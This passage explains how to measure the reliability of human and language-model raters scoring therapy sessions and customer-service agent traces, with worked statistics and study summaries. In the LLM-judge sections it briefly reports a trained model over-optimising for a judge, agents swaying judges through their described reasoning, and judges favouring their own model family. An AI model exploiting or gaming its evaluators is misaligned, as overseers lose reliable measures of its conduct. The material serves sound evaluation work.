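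A threshold based on raw agreement is easier to reach by chance than one that corrects for chance. Gutermann and colleagues' two raters agreed 99.2% of the time on whether each of 44 interventions had occurred, but most of the 44 were absent from any given session, so the raters could agree often just by marking interventions absent. The ACTonFood researchers discarded data when the raters' agreement fell below 80%. This removes unreliable scores, but it probably also removes the sessions that were hardest to judge, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

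The amount of training raters receive varies widely. In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)*, Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues (2026) gave five raters 10 hours of training on the scale and the study manual. The *Study protocol* for a trial with African American families facing a parent's cancer called for 20 hours, with excerpts that showed low, medium and high scores on each item. Gutermann and colleagues' raters had 46 hours of training in the treatment itself and had already used it with patients.

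Raters need practical knowledge of a procedure to recognise when an agent had good reason to skip a step. Someone rating refund traces could gain it by handling a few refunds under the protocol.

Raters should also not know which result the researchers hope for. The two ACTonFood raters did not know which treatment each group had received. In *Assessing mentalization in practice* (Yirmiya, Marjoribanks and colleagues, 2025), raters could not see each other's scores, and nobody rated a session they had run. Blinding is imperfect in therapy, because a rater who hears a therapist set a thought diary as homework can guess that the treatment is CBT. A shop comparing two versions of its refund agent can remove the version name from each trace, although a rater may still recognise one version's style.

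Training seems to improve agreement. *Training Effects with the Observer-Rated Cognitive Errors* tracked raters over six months on two scales. Their agreement improved during basic training, then improved by a smaller amount when they calibrated their scores with each other. In Couturier and colleagues' study, one rater, a clinician with basic knowledge of the treatment but no training in rating it, reached at least fair agreement with the expert on 7 of 13 items.

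Raters who settle every disagreement together can develop shared habits that an outsider would not recognise, so it helps to compare their scores with those of someone outside the group.

### One rater or the average of several

Averaging several raters' scores gives a more reliable score because some of their errors cancel out. If real differences between traces and a single rater's errors contribute equally to the variance in scores, the single-rater ICC is 0.50. Averaging the scores of three raters whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to a third, which raises the ICC to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

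The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the single-rater figure:

ICCₖ = *k* × ICC₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC₁)

With a single-rater ICC of 0.50, the results are:

- two raters: 1.0 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67
- three raters: 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75
- four raters: 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.80

Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take nine.

Real ratings can follow this formula closely. Yirmiya and colleagues tested a scale for mentalization-based treatment, which helps people understand their own and others' thoughts and feelings. In group sessions, the ICC for the therapist's "not-knowing stance", an attitude of open curiosity, was 0.50 for a single rater and 0.75 for the average of three. *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* reports 0.64 for one rater's score on session structure and 0.84 for the average, the value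 the formula predicts for three raters.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If all four raters mistake a friendly agent for a careful one, the average will contain the same mistake, and the high ICC will not show it.

An ICC for the average of several raters can also make a scale look more reliable than an ICC for a single rater. In Gutermann and colleagues' study, the lowest adherence ICC was 0.76 for the average of two raters, which corresponds to about 0.61 for one rater alone. The right figure to report depends on how many people scored each session in the main data. If two raters score a small sample to measure agreement and one rater scores everything else, most of the scores have only single-rater reliability.

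### How closely trained raters agree

In *Evaluating Delivery of a CBT-Based Group Intervention for Schoolchildren With Emotional Problems*, Rasmussen, Patras and colleagues (2021) compared five student raters with an expert. The programme was for Norwegian schoolchildren with symptoms of anxiety or depression. The students trained for about 14 hours, with one day on the scale and two shorter days on the programme. They also had to reach consensus with the expert on three videos. One person scored most of the 239 sessions, and 66 sessions also had a second score to measure agreement.

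| Study | Raters and training | ICC, total or average score | ICC, individual items or domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Five students, about 14 hours | 0.60 | 0.40–0.74 |
| Yirmiya and colleagues, group sessions | 17 people who knew the treatment, 7 hours on the scale | 0.76 | 0.49–0.63 |
| Yirmiya and colleagues, individual sessions | Same raters | 0.95 | 0.64–0.85 |
| Mehl and colleagues | Five raters, 10 hours | 0.77 | Not given |
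| Marino and colleagues | Ten novices, twice-weekly meetings for two months | 0.88 | 0.63–0.88 |

The figures from Rasmussen and colleagues and from Yirmiya and colleagues are for a single rater. With three raters, Yirmiya and colleagues' figures for domain scores reached 0.74 to 0.84 for group sessions and 0.84 to 0.95 for individual sessions.

The number of training hours doesn't predict agreement across these studies, partly because the raters began with different experience. Ten of the 17 raters in Yirmiya and colleagues' study were certified in the treatment they were scoring, so seven hours on a new scale may have been enough for them. Mehl and colleagues' figure is imprecise because it comes from only 13 recordings.

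Total scores are usually more reliable than individual items because errors on different items partly cancel out. A shop might therefore be able to trust an agent's overall competence score but not its score on the item for explaining decisions.

Raters have often shown only modest agreement on the CTRS. An early estimate of the scale's reliability was 0.59. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, consultants who had trained on a standard set of recordings reached 0.61 on 15 sessions, but they agreed in 93% of those sessions on whether the therapist had reached the usual pass mark of 40 out of 66. Raters can differ by several points and still agree on who passes if most therapists score well above or below the mark. The same raters might agree much less often about therapists who score around 40.

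#### Visible acts and judgements

Raters tend to agree more about specific acts than about the general quality of a conversation. The students in the school study came closest to the expert on whether the group leaders had completed one of the session's goals (0.74), and were furthest from the expert on collaboration (0.40) and flexibility (0.42). On the CBT competence scale that Lervik and colleagues tested, the ICC was 0.72 for assigning homework but 0.12 for summarising during the session. The two raters gave summarising almost identical average scores (3.01 and 3.03), but they disagreed about which sessions deserved higher scores.

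In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, researchers scored motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. They counted specific behaviours, such as open questions, and gave each session five overall ratings. Agreement on the overall ratings was so low that the researchers dropped them and used only the counts.

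Raters can agree more easily on homework than on collaboration because homework usually comes up at a particular moment, so two raters can point to the same sentence. Collaboration is spread across an hour, and each rater has to decide which moments matter and how much. Couturier and colleagues found the best agreement in the first session of family-based treatment, which has the most clearly prescribed tasks.

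Raters don't always agree more on visible acts than on judgements. Lervik and colleagues' raters agreed poorly on checking the patient's mood (0.25), a seemingly simple, visible act, because the item asked how well the therapist did it and one rater was much more generous than the other. In the CTSR-4 study, the single-rater ICC for the therapeutic relationship was 0.64, the same as for session structure. Judgements can be reliable, but they probably need clearer anchors and more practice.

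Yirmiya and colleagues' scale asks raters to note specific interventions as evidence but score only six broad domains. An older scale for the same treatment had 17 items, and raters often disagreed about which interventions counted towards some of them. Agreement on the new scale was high, although the study did not compare the two scales on the same sessions. Two raters can also give a domain the same score for different reasons, which would make it harder for a programmer to find out what an agent did wrong.

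#### When a low ICC does not mean careless raters

Because an ICC falls when the sessions are alike, it helps to work out the typical error in points too, which is roughly

error = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

In the school study, the standard deviation was about 2.2 points for the session goal and 1.3 for collaboration. The typical error was therefore about 1.1 points for the goal (2.2 × √0.26) and 1.0 for collaboration (1.3 × √0.60). The students were about as precise on both items, but the sessions differed much less in collaboration, so errors of similar size made the sessions harder to tell apart on that item.

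This may also explain why Yirmiya and colleagues found higher agreement in individual sessions than in group sessions. Domain scores varied more in individual sessions, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in group sessions. By the same rough calculation, the errors for most domains were no smaller in individual sessions.

The shop should report the typical error in points alongside the ICC, because a refund agent may handle nearly every conversation the same way. An error of half a point may be acceptable for checking whether an agent is good enough, but too large for ranking two similar agents.

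### Choosing sessions and sharing the work

Rating is slow, so most studies score only a sample of sessions. Yirmiya and colleagues' raters needed about 65 minutes for a 50-minute individual session and two hours for a 75-minute group session. Mehl and colleagues chose 20% of sessions at random, as did the ACTonFood team, and the trial for families facing cancer planned to score 25%.

A small random sample can miss parts of the treatment. Among the 30 sessions Gutermann and colleagues drew, session 12 came up five times and a dozen other session numbers never came up. Rasmussen and colleagues chose a random starting point for each group and recorded four consecutive children's sessions. This made recording easier and covered different parts of the programme, but consecutive sessions have the same leaders and children, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated sessions.

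It is simpler to score each patient's treatment at one fixed point. Connolly Gibbons, Mack and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder*, planned to score one early session per patient, usually the third. This makes patients easy to compare but doesn't show what happens later in treatment. An early score could also be misleading, since Couturier and colleagues cite evidence that therapists' adherence to family-based treatment declines over its three phases.

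Raters can also score part of a session. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a standard scale for that method, uses a 20-minute segment. Couturier and colleagues cite a study in which about nine minutes of a motivational interviewing session were enough. Short segments make sense for this method because a counsellor asks questions and reflects the client's answers throughout. The refund agent should verify identity only once, so a segment from the middle of a trace could easily miss that check.

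Connolly Gibbons and colleagues divided the scoring using a balanced incomplete block design. Each treatment had four raters, and three of them scored each session. The design is incomplete because no rater scores every session, and balanced because every pair of raters has the same number of sessions in common. With raters A, B, C and D, the possible trios are ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. If each trio scored 50 of 200 traces, each rater would score 150 and each pair would share 100. Researchers could then compare any two raters' scores on the traces they shared to see whether one was consistently harsher.

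The raters also scored 20 randomly chosen cases from the other treatment, without being told how the study was designed. Mixing in those cases lets researchers check whether the scale distinguishes the two therapies.

### A rating plan for 200 refund traces

Suppose the shop wants to compare its current refund agent with a new version, using 100 traces from each. A script scores the four adherence items that depend only on tool calls. Four human raters score the other five adherence items and the three competence items.

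A random sample might contain few of the cases that test the protocol's conditions. For each version, the shop could instead choose 50 ordinary cases, 25 orders above $200 and 25 cheaper orders near or past the 30-day limit. It would then have to weight the results by each group's share of real cases. Suppose a version breaks the protocol in 2 of the ordinary cases and 5 in each of the other groups, or 12% of the sample. If 90% of the shop's real cases are ordinary and each of the other groups makes up 5%, the estimated overall rate is 5.6% (0.90 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% + 0.05 × 20%).

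Before starting, the raters would read the protocol, handle a few test refunds and discuss ten practice traces. Each rater would then score 20 more traces alone, to be compared with scores already agreed on by the person who wrote the protocol and an experienced refunds employee. Each yes-or-no item should be broken in about half of these 20 traces, because a rater who passes everything would look accurate if violations were rare. With an even split, four wrong verdicts on an item give a kappa of about 0.60. Four errors is a reasonable limit for most items, but a rater who misses a promised exception should practise more before starting, because that item can fail the whole run.

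The shop then has to decide how many people should read each trace. The table assumes a single-rater ICC of 0.50.

| Design | Total ratings | Ratings per rater | Reliability of one trace's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four raters score every trace | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Three of the four score every trace | 600 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Two of the four score every trace | 400 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Two score 72 traces, one scores the other 128 | 272 | 68 | 0.67 or 0.50 |

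The last design is probably the best here because the shop mainly wants to compare averages. If *T* is the true variance between traces and *E* the error variance of one rater, the variance of an average over *n* traces with *k* raters each is

(*T* + *E*/*k*) / *n*

If *T* and *E* are equal, using four raters per trace instead of one reduces the uncertainty in the average by only about a fifth. Having one rater score four times as many traces would take the same effort and halve the uncertainty. Several raters per trace make more sense when each score has consequences, for example when a customer's compensation depends on it.

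Each of the six possible pairs of raters would score 12 of the 72 shared traces, six from each version. Each rater would also score 32 traces alone, 16 from each version. A harsh rater would then affect both versions equally. If each trace took ten minutes, a rater would finish in a little over 11 hours.

The shop should remove version names, dates, later complaints and the script's results before giving raters the traces. Raters could score competence from the messages before opening the tool calls, to limit the halo effect. They would read whole traces in random order and rescore a few fixed traces along the way to catch drift in their scoring.

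The 72 shared traces would give an ICC or kappa for every item. They would also include traces that only one rater flagged and traces that neither did, which gives some evidence of missed violations. When two raters disagree on a serious breach, a third person can decide, as in He and colleagues' study. The shop should keep the two original verdicts along with the final one, because disagreement between trained raters may reveal an ambiguity in the protocol.

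## Language models as raters

Four people would each need more than 11 hours to work through 200 refund traces, and a large shop could produce that many in a morning. A language model can apply the same written scale to all of them, and many of the studies described so far used one as a rater, or LLM judge. A shop could require the judge, like a new human rater, to agree with experts on material they have already scored. Psychotherapy researchers have tested LLM judges this way, using scales designed for human raters.

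### TherapyGym and its judge

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) built a judge for the CTRS, the 11-item scale for CBT. They collected 116 short text conversations in which one language model played a therapist and another played a patient. Two licensed practitioners trained in CBT, both co-authors, gave 993 ratings without knowing which model had played the therapist. Both scored 23 of the conversations, and only one scored each of the others.

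The researchers measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works like kappa but also suits graded scales, because it counts a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. It ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery, the skill of using questions to help patients reach their own conclusions, to 0.72 for pacing. These figures are imprecise because the experts rated so few of the same conversations. For guided discovery, the 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.68. The researchers excluded that skill and another with low agreement from their later training.

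The best judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet when given the scale's instructions and an example of each skill. On the nine remaining skills, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts'. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two raters order the conversations, so a lenient judge that gave every therapist two extra points would have the same correlation.

The judge also looked for four safety problems, such as failing to respond to a crisis. Its average recall, the share of expert-identified problems that it found, was 0.90, but its average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.55. The judge found 61 of 71 problems, a pooled recall of 0.86, and raised 68 false alarms. The average recall is higher than the pooled figure partly because one category had only two cases, and the judge found both. These rates could be acceptable if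 a person reviews every flag, but not if each flag automatically fails a run.

Huang and colleagues then tried the judge on 133 real sessions led by clinicians. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored sessions labelled high quality 0.41 on average and those labelled low quality 0.13. Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026) used the same collection in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* and described its labels as coarse, because they come from the context of the original videos and not from expert ratings of fidelity. The judge's scores evidently distinguish good counselling from bad, but this test can't show whether it can identify CBT, because the sessions are examples of motivational interviewing.

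### The limit set by the experts

Expert scores contain errors, so even a perfect judge would not match them perfectly. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the expert's, then

correlation with expert = correlation with true score × √(expert's reliability)

On the nine skills that Huang and colleagues kept, the two experts' scores had an average correlation of about 0.61. If that is the reliability of one expert, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that expert's at only √0.61, or 0.78. The actual judge's 0.56 would then imply a correlation of about 0.72 with the true scores. This is a rough estimate, especially since the judge and the experts may make some of the same mistakes.

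A judge's agreement with the expert could rise above 0.78 only if the judge reproduced that expert's personal habits. This makes it hard to use such data to show that a judge is better than an expert, or to choose between two very good judges. Averaging the scores of four experts would raise the limit to about 0.93. Researchers can also use traces in which they planted the violation themselves, so they know the right answer.

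A judge that performs about as well as a human rater can look better if it is compared with the raters' average while they are compared with each other. Kamaleddin and colleagues compared a judge with 16 human raters on ten motivational interviewing transcripts. The judge's ICC with the raters' average was 0.96, while the ICC between individual raters was 0.87. But when the researchers compared each person with the average of the other 15, the median ICC was 0.94. Thirteen of the raters came from an online recruitment site, so the study does not compare the judge with experts.

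### Using the scores as a training reward

Huang and colleagues used their judge to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a therapist. The model held nearly 18,000 practice conversations with simulated patients, and the judge scored each one on the nine skills. The training software subtracted a small penalty for each safety problem, then made the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The run cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

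Several raters then scored conversations from before and after training. The table shows the average skill score, from 0 to 1.

| Rater | Conversations per version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge used in training | 20 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| The two experts | 20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 30 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| A clinician from outside the project | 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

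Training a model on a judge's scores can teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Here, the judge's scores rose by 0.43 and the experts' scores by 0.42. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the judge, the judge's scores should have risen much more than the experts'. The researchers also tried simple tricks on the judge, but inserting extra CBT terms into 320 sessions left the average score at 0.23, and making the replies longer had no effect.

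Agreement between the judge and the experts is evidence against flaws specific to the judge, but it can't rule out flaws in the scale, because all these raters used the same one. A model could learn to do whatever the CTRS rewards, such as proposing an agenda, even when it doesn't suit the patient, and every rater who followed the CTRS would give it credit. Similarly, a refund agent trained on the competence scale might explain every decision at length to customers who only want their money back.

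Huang and colleagues saw something like this when they removed the safety penalty. The model's skill score reached 0.53, but its average rate of safety problems was 0.43, slightly higher than the 0.38 measured before training. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.13 according to the judge and 0.20 according to the experts. A therapist can evidently score fairly well on the nine skills without responding properly to a crisis.

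Scores also rose on the two skills that the researchers had left out of the reward. In one comparison, the judge's score for guided discovery went from 0.11 to 0.75. The model may have become better at CBT in general, or the judge may show a halo effect, as human raters do.

Rewards based on a judge can go wrong in customer service too. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break its policies. Code checked 16 of the 20 policies, and a language-model judge helped check the other four. They observed that the trained customer over-optimised for the judge's verdicts, so they scored all the methods again using only code.

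### Scoring hour-long sessions

The TherapyGym conversations had only ten messages each. Pillai and colleagues used real therapy sessions that lasted an hour and averaged about 180 turns. Two supervisors scored 30 of the 318 sessions on the 60-item CTS-Psy, including ten that they both scored, on which their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. The researchers then tested three models that a clinic could run on its own computers to keep the transcripts private.

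Each model received either all 60 items at once or smaller groups, down to one six-item category at a time. In one version, the model scored an item and then justified the score. In another, it first collected relevant passages and compared them with the item, then decided on a score. A third version added a round of criticism and revision.

The researchers' preferred setup had Qwen3.5-9B work on one category at a time, collecting evidence before scoring. Its balanced accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.61 when the model scored all 60 items at once. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on items the therapist met and its accuracy on items the therapist missed, so guessing would get 0.50. The model's agreement with the supervisors (kappa 0.46) was well below the supervisors' agreement with each other.

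Smaller groups of items did not help every model. The largest model, Gemma4-26B, did best with all 60 items and a round of criticism, reaching a kappa of 0.50. Collecting evidence first raised its balanced accuracy on the full scale from 0.55 to 0.69. The best results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared 45 combinations of model and method on the same 30 sessions.

Qwen's accuracy also varied by category. It was 0.87 for social skills training but only 0.53 for collaboration, 0.54 for feedback and 0.55 for guided discovery. The TherapyGym experts also had their lowest alpha on guided discovery. A model judge is therefore likely to be trustworthy on some items and not others.

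Pillai and colleagues also scored 102 sessions from a separate trial in which the same therapist delivered both CBT and general supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five CBT-specific skills, and the difference was statistically significant for all but guided discovery, where the judge had earlier done little better than guessing. The two treatments are quite different, so the result is weaker evidence that the judge can tell good CBT from mediocre CBT.

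### Correcting a judge with a small human-scored sample

Pillai and colleagues also estimated fidelity in the 288 sessions that no supervisor had scored. They used prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects a judge's average over many cases with a small sample that experts have also scored. A shop could use it to estimate how often its refund agent follows the protocol:

1. The judge scores 1,000 randomly chosen traces and passes 90% of them.
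2. The shop randomly selects another 100 traces from the same period, and both the judge and a trained person score them. The judge passes 92 and the person passes 84.
3. The judge was 8 percentage points too generous on the shared traces, so the shop subtracts 8 from 90 and gets a corrected estimate of 82%.
4. The shop calculates the uncertainty in both the judge's average and the correction.

If *N* is the number of traces that only the judge scored and *n* is the number that both scored, the variance of the corrected estimate is

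(variance of judge's scores / *N*) + (variance of person's score minus judge's score / *n*)

Suppose the judge wrongly passed nine of the shared traces and wrongly failed one. The 95% interval would be about 76% to 88%. Using only the person's 100 scores would give 77% to 91%, so the judge makes the estimate a little more precise. A more accurate judge would help more because its disagreements with the person would vary less. A poor judge could make the interval wider than using the person's scores alone.

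In Pillai and colleagues' study, the correction for the chosen version of Qwen was only −1 percentage point. When Gemma4-26B scored before looking for evidence, it overstated fidelity by about 24 to 28 points. Qwen's correction was small because its harsh and generous errors nearly cancelled out, but its kappa of 0.46 shows that many of its individual verdicts were wrong.

The method corrects the average but not the individual verdicts, so the shop can't use it to decide which refunds to investigate. It also relies on the person being right. The shared traces must be a random sample from the same group as the rest, and the shop would need a new sample for a new version of its agent, because the judge might make different mistakes on that version's traces.

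### How well judges score agent traces

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that judging how an agent worked can mean following hundreds of steps, while judging the result only requires looking at the final state. Recent comparisons of language models with human raters have had very different results, partly because the tasks differed.

*ClawTrack* (2026) had a judge and three experienced professionals score 50 turns of agents' work on four aspects of the process. *iPrefBench* (2026) checked each of 100 runs by phone-operating agents against a list of specific criteria. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had a panel of three recent models look for policy violations in 30 runs. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge labelled the kind of activity in each of 56 agent steps.

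| Study | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawTrack* | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| *iPrefBench* | 0.89 | Not measured, one person per run |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | 0.11 for grounding, 0.43 for retrieval | Not measured, one person |

The panel of three models agreed with the human verdict on 24 of 30 runs (80%), but it found only one of the five violations and raised two false alarms. Marking every run as compliant would have matched the human verdict on 25 runs.

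How well language models agree with human raters also depends on the question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled each of 200 examples of coding agents' work. Model judges agreed strongly with the human labels on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read the required files. They had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions from beginning to end.

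In *CompliBench*, the test closest to the refund case, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 customer-service conversations and secretly changed some of the agent's guidelines, so they knew which turns broke the original rules. GPT-5, the best of the general models whose results they list, flagged 78% to 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry. It identified the right guideline and verdict at every turn in only 28% to 47% of conversations. That figure is low partly because one wrong turn fails the whole conversation. A judge that was right on 95% of turns would get all 17 turns of a typical conversation right only about 42% of the time. The researchers had also kept the violations that another judge missed, so everyday mistakes should be easier to find.

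### Leniency, wording and model families

Language models used as judges often approve work they should reject. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a refund agent followed the protocol in 60% of runs, a judge that recognised 96% of the compliant runs and 25% of the non-compliant ones would pass about 88% of all runs (0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75).

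Some judges are too strict instead. The TherapyGym judge raised more false safety flags than correct ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, several judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, but one did the opposite. A team therefore has to measure both error rates for its own judge. It can then use them to estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further.

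Wording can also affect a judge's verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's account of its reasoning can sway a judge even when the agent's actions stay the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that judges may prefer the longer of two traces or overlook a tool call with the wrong arguments. A judge with these weaknesses might accept a refund agent's message, "Thanks, I've confirmed your details", as proof that the agent checked the customer's identity.

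#### Favouring their own family

Measuring favouritism is hard because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing judges from four older model families on the same answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the others. The judges also chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Scoring each trace separately on a fixed scale avoids this order effect.

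Scoring with a rubric doesn't eliminate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no items that a program could verify, so they could identify the judges' errors. On coding tests, GPT-5 made few errors overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, most judges favoured themselves only slightly, and the difference was significant for only two of the twelve. A few judges were harsher on their own answers to medical questions.

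These results add to the doubt about Cao and colleagues' comparison on τ-bench, in which GPT-5 judged its own runs and came out best. Hiding the models' names would probably not have solved the problem, since doing so removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical tests in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

Using several model judges helps, though less than using several people might. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Because of these shared errors, the formula for averaging human raters would overstate the reliability of a panel of models.

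### A qualification test for a judge

The refund shop can test a language-model judge much as it tests its human raters, with some additions. A script already scores the four adherence items that depend only on tool calls, so the judge needs to qualify on the other five adherence items and the three competence items.

People should rate a sample before the shop tests a model as a judge. *Skill Coverage* (2026) had two people independently label a sample to check that the rules were clear, and only then compared a judge with them. If the shop's raters can't agree on an item, the shop should rewrite the item before testing a judge on it. The people and the judge should see the same material, as they did in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026). Here, that means the protocol, the messages, the tool calls and their results, without the version name or the agent's closing summary. For each item, the judge should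 quote the relevant part of the trace before giving a score, and a script can check that the quotation appears in the trace.

The human raters' test had 20 traces, with about half breaking each item. A judge needs a longer test because it may score every trace the shop produces, and any blind spot will affect all of them. If the judge found 9 of 10 violations of an item, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would be about 60% to 98%. If it found 36 of 40, the interval would narrow to about 77% to 96%. The shop could use 40 traces that break each item and 40 that don't, and set a separate pass mark for each group.

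Some of these traces should target the known weaknesses of judges:

| Test trace | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The bare run and the full run, with identical replies | Only the full run passes the items on opening the order and reading the delivery date |
| The order record shows $48 but the agent offers $84 | Fails the item on stating the right amount |
| The customer replies "yes, but wasn't it $52?" and the agent issues the refund | Fails the item on the customer's agreement |
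| The agent writes "leave it with me, I'm sure we can sort something out" about a late return | Fails the item on promising exceptions |
| The full run with the agent's messages rewritten in a warmer tone | Same adherence scores as before |

A judge that does well on a test split evenly between violations and good runs can still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of good runs, and that 2% of real runs violate a particular item in the procedure. In 1,000 runs, it would find 18 of the 20 violations but also flag 98 good runs. A person could review all 116 flagged runs, but the judge shouldn't fail runs on that item without review.

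For the competence items, the shop can have three people score each trace, then check whether the judge agrees with the average of two of them about as closely as the third person does. It should also compare the judge's average score with theirs, because a consistently generous judge could still rank the traces correctly. If the judge will compare two versions of the agent, the test must include traces from both, and the judge should preferably come from a different model family than either. Otherwise, a difference in the judge's errors could look like a difference between the agents.

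The shop should adjust the judge's instructions on one set of traces and run the final test on another. It should then keep the model version, the instructions and the trace format fixed, and repeat the test if any of them changes. People would still score a random sample of new traces, and prediction-powered inference could use their scores to correct the judge's averages. Human raters would also keep scoring any item on which the judge failed.

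## Drift over time and when nobody is checking

A rater who passes a qualification test in January may score differently by June. Suppose the refund agent's average fidelity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.80 to 0.70 over those months. The agent may have become worse at following the protocol, the rater may have become harsher, or customers may have brought harder cases. Raters and performers can also behave differently when they think someone is watching, so a change in how the shop runs its checks could change the score too.

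Reusing the same material can separate some of these explanations. If a rater rescores old traces and the scores change, the rater has changed, because the traces are the same. If the agent repeats the same test cases and its behavior changes by more than its usual run-to-run variation, the agent has changed. The effect of being watched is harder to isolate, because an announced check is a form of watching.

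### Observers who believed nobody was checking

Psychologists ran into this problem around 1970, when many of them were paying students to watch children and record their behaviour with a written code. Researchers usually tested these observers during training and trusted them afterwards. In *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970), John Reid kept checking in secret and found that every observer became markedly less accurate. Reid and DeMaster report in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* that agreement with the correct codes dropped by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day the observers believed nobody was checking them. The observers were using a difficult code with 33 categories, typically after only six hours of training.

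Inexperience doesn't seem to fully explain the fall in agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors check observers simultaneously, each using a slightly different version of the code. When the observers knew that one assessor was checking them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the hidden one. When they didn't know they were being checked, their agreement with both assessors fell substantially, and they recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor did. According to Reid and DeMaster, these observers had at least three months of training and experience and a code with only nine categories, but their agreement fell even further than in Reid's study.

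The observers seem to have adjusted their scoring to match whoever was checking it. When raters know who the checker is, high agreement therefore partly reflects how well they can predict that person's scoring.

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested whether different kinds of checks would help keep observers reliable. Eighteen students coded videotapes of mothers and children, training until they reached 70% agreement with the correct codes two days in a row. The researchers then told six that nobody would check their work, six that there would be announced spot checks, and six that someone would later check a random 20% of their coding sheets. The researchers actually checked everyone throughout.

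Average agreement fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the next day, and it stayed between 57% and 71% for the remaining six sessions. Agreement declined in all three groups, and the differences between them were not significant. Only the spot-check group did significantly better on the two announced days than on the days around them.

With six people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from random checks. Some of the initial fall may also have followed lucky scores in training, which stopped as soon as an observer had done well twice in a row. Agreement was also lower for more complicated scenes (a correlation of −0.52). Luck and scene complexity don't explain the improvement on announced days well, which suggests the observers could have scored more accurately if they had kept trying.

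Reid and DeMaster's two small pilot studies had similar results. One pair of observers agreed 82% of the time at the end of training and 27% on the first day they thought nobody could compare their work. Two other pairs, who expected announced checks, agreed 57% to 66% of the time on ordinary days and 76% and 72% on the two check days. Midway through the study, these four students happened to attend a psychology lecture that described Reid's secret checks. Their agreement rose nearly to the training standard that afternoon and fell again the next day.

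Alan Kazdin's 1977 review, *Artifact, Bias, and Complexity of Assessment*, distinguished such reactions to being checked from observer drift, a gradual change in how someone applies the code. Taplin and Reid had called their result drift, but the fall was sudden and then levelled off. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since more practice with the code may help a rater who has forgotten the definitions but not one who is careful only when checked.

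### Raters who drift together

Raters who work together can keep agreeing while they all move away from the manual. Inter-rater reliability can't reveal this consensual drift, because the raters make the same errors.

Wildman, in the master's thesis *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (about 1974), trained eight pairs of students to use a code for recording disruptive behaviour in a nursery school. A trainer taught four of the pairs, and the other four worked out their own interpretation of the code. Average agreement was 66% in both groups, but the students with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour, a difference that agreement alone would not have shown.

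Students also agreed more with their own partner (70%) than with members of other pairs (62%). Wildman quotes a review by O'Leary and Kent, who found differences between groups of observers large enough to distort a comparison of two treatments. These differences changed over time, so researchers could not correct for them with a fixed adjustment for each group.

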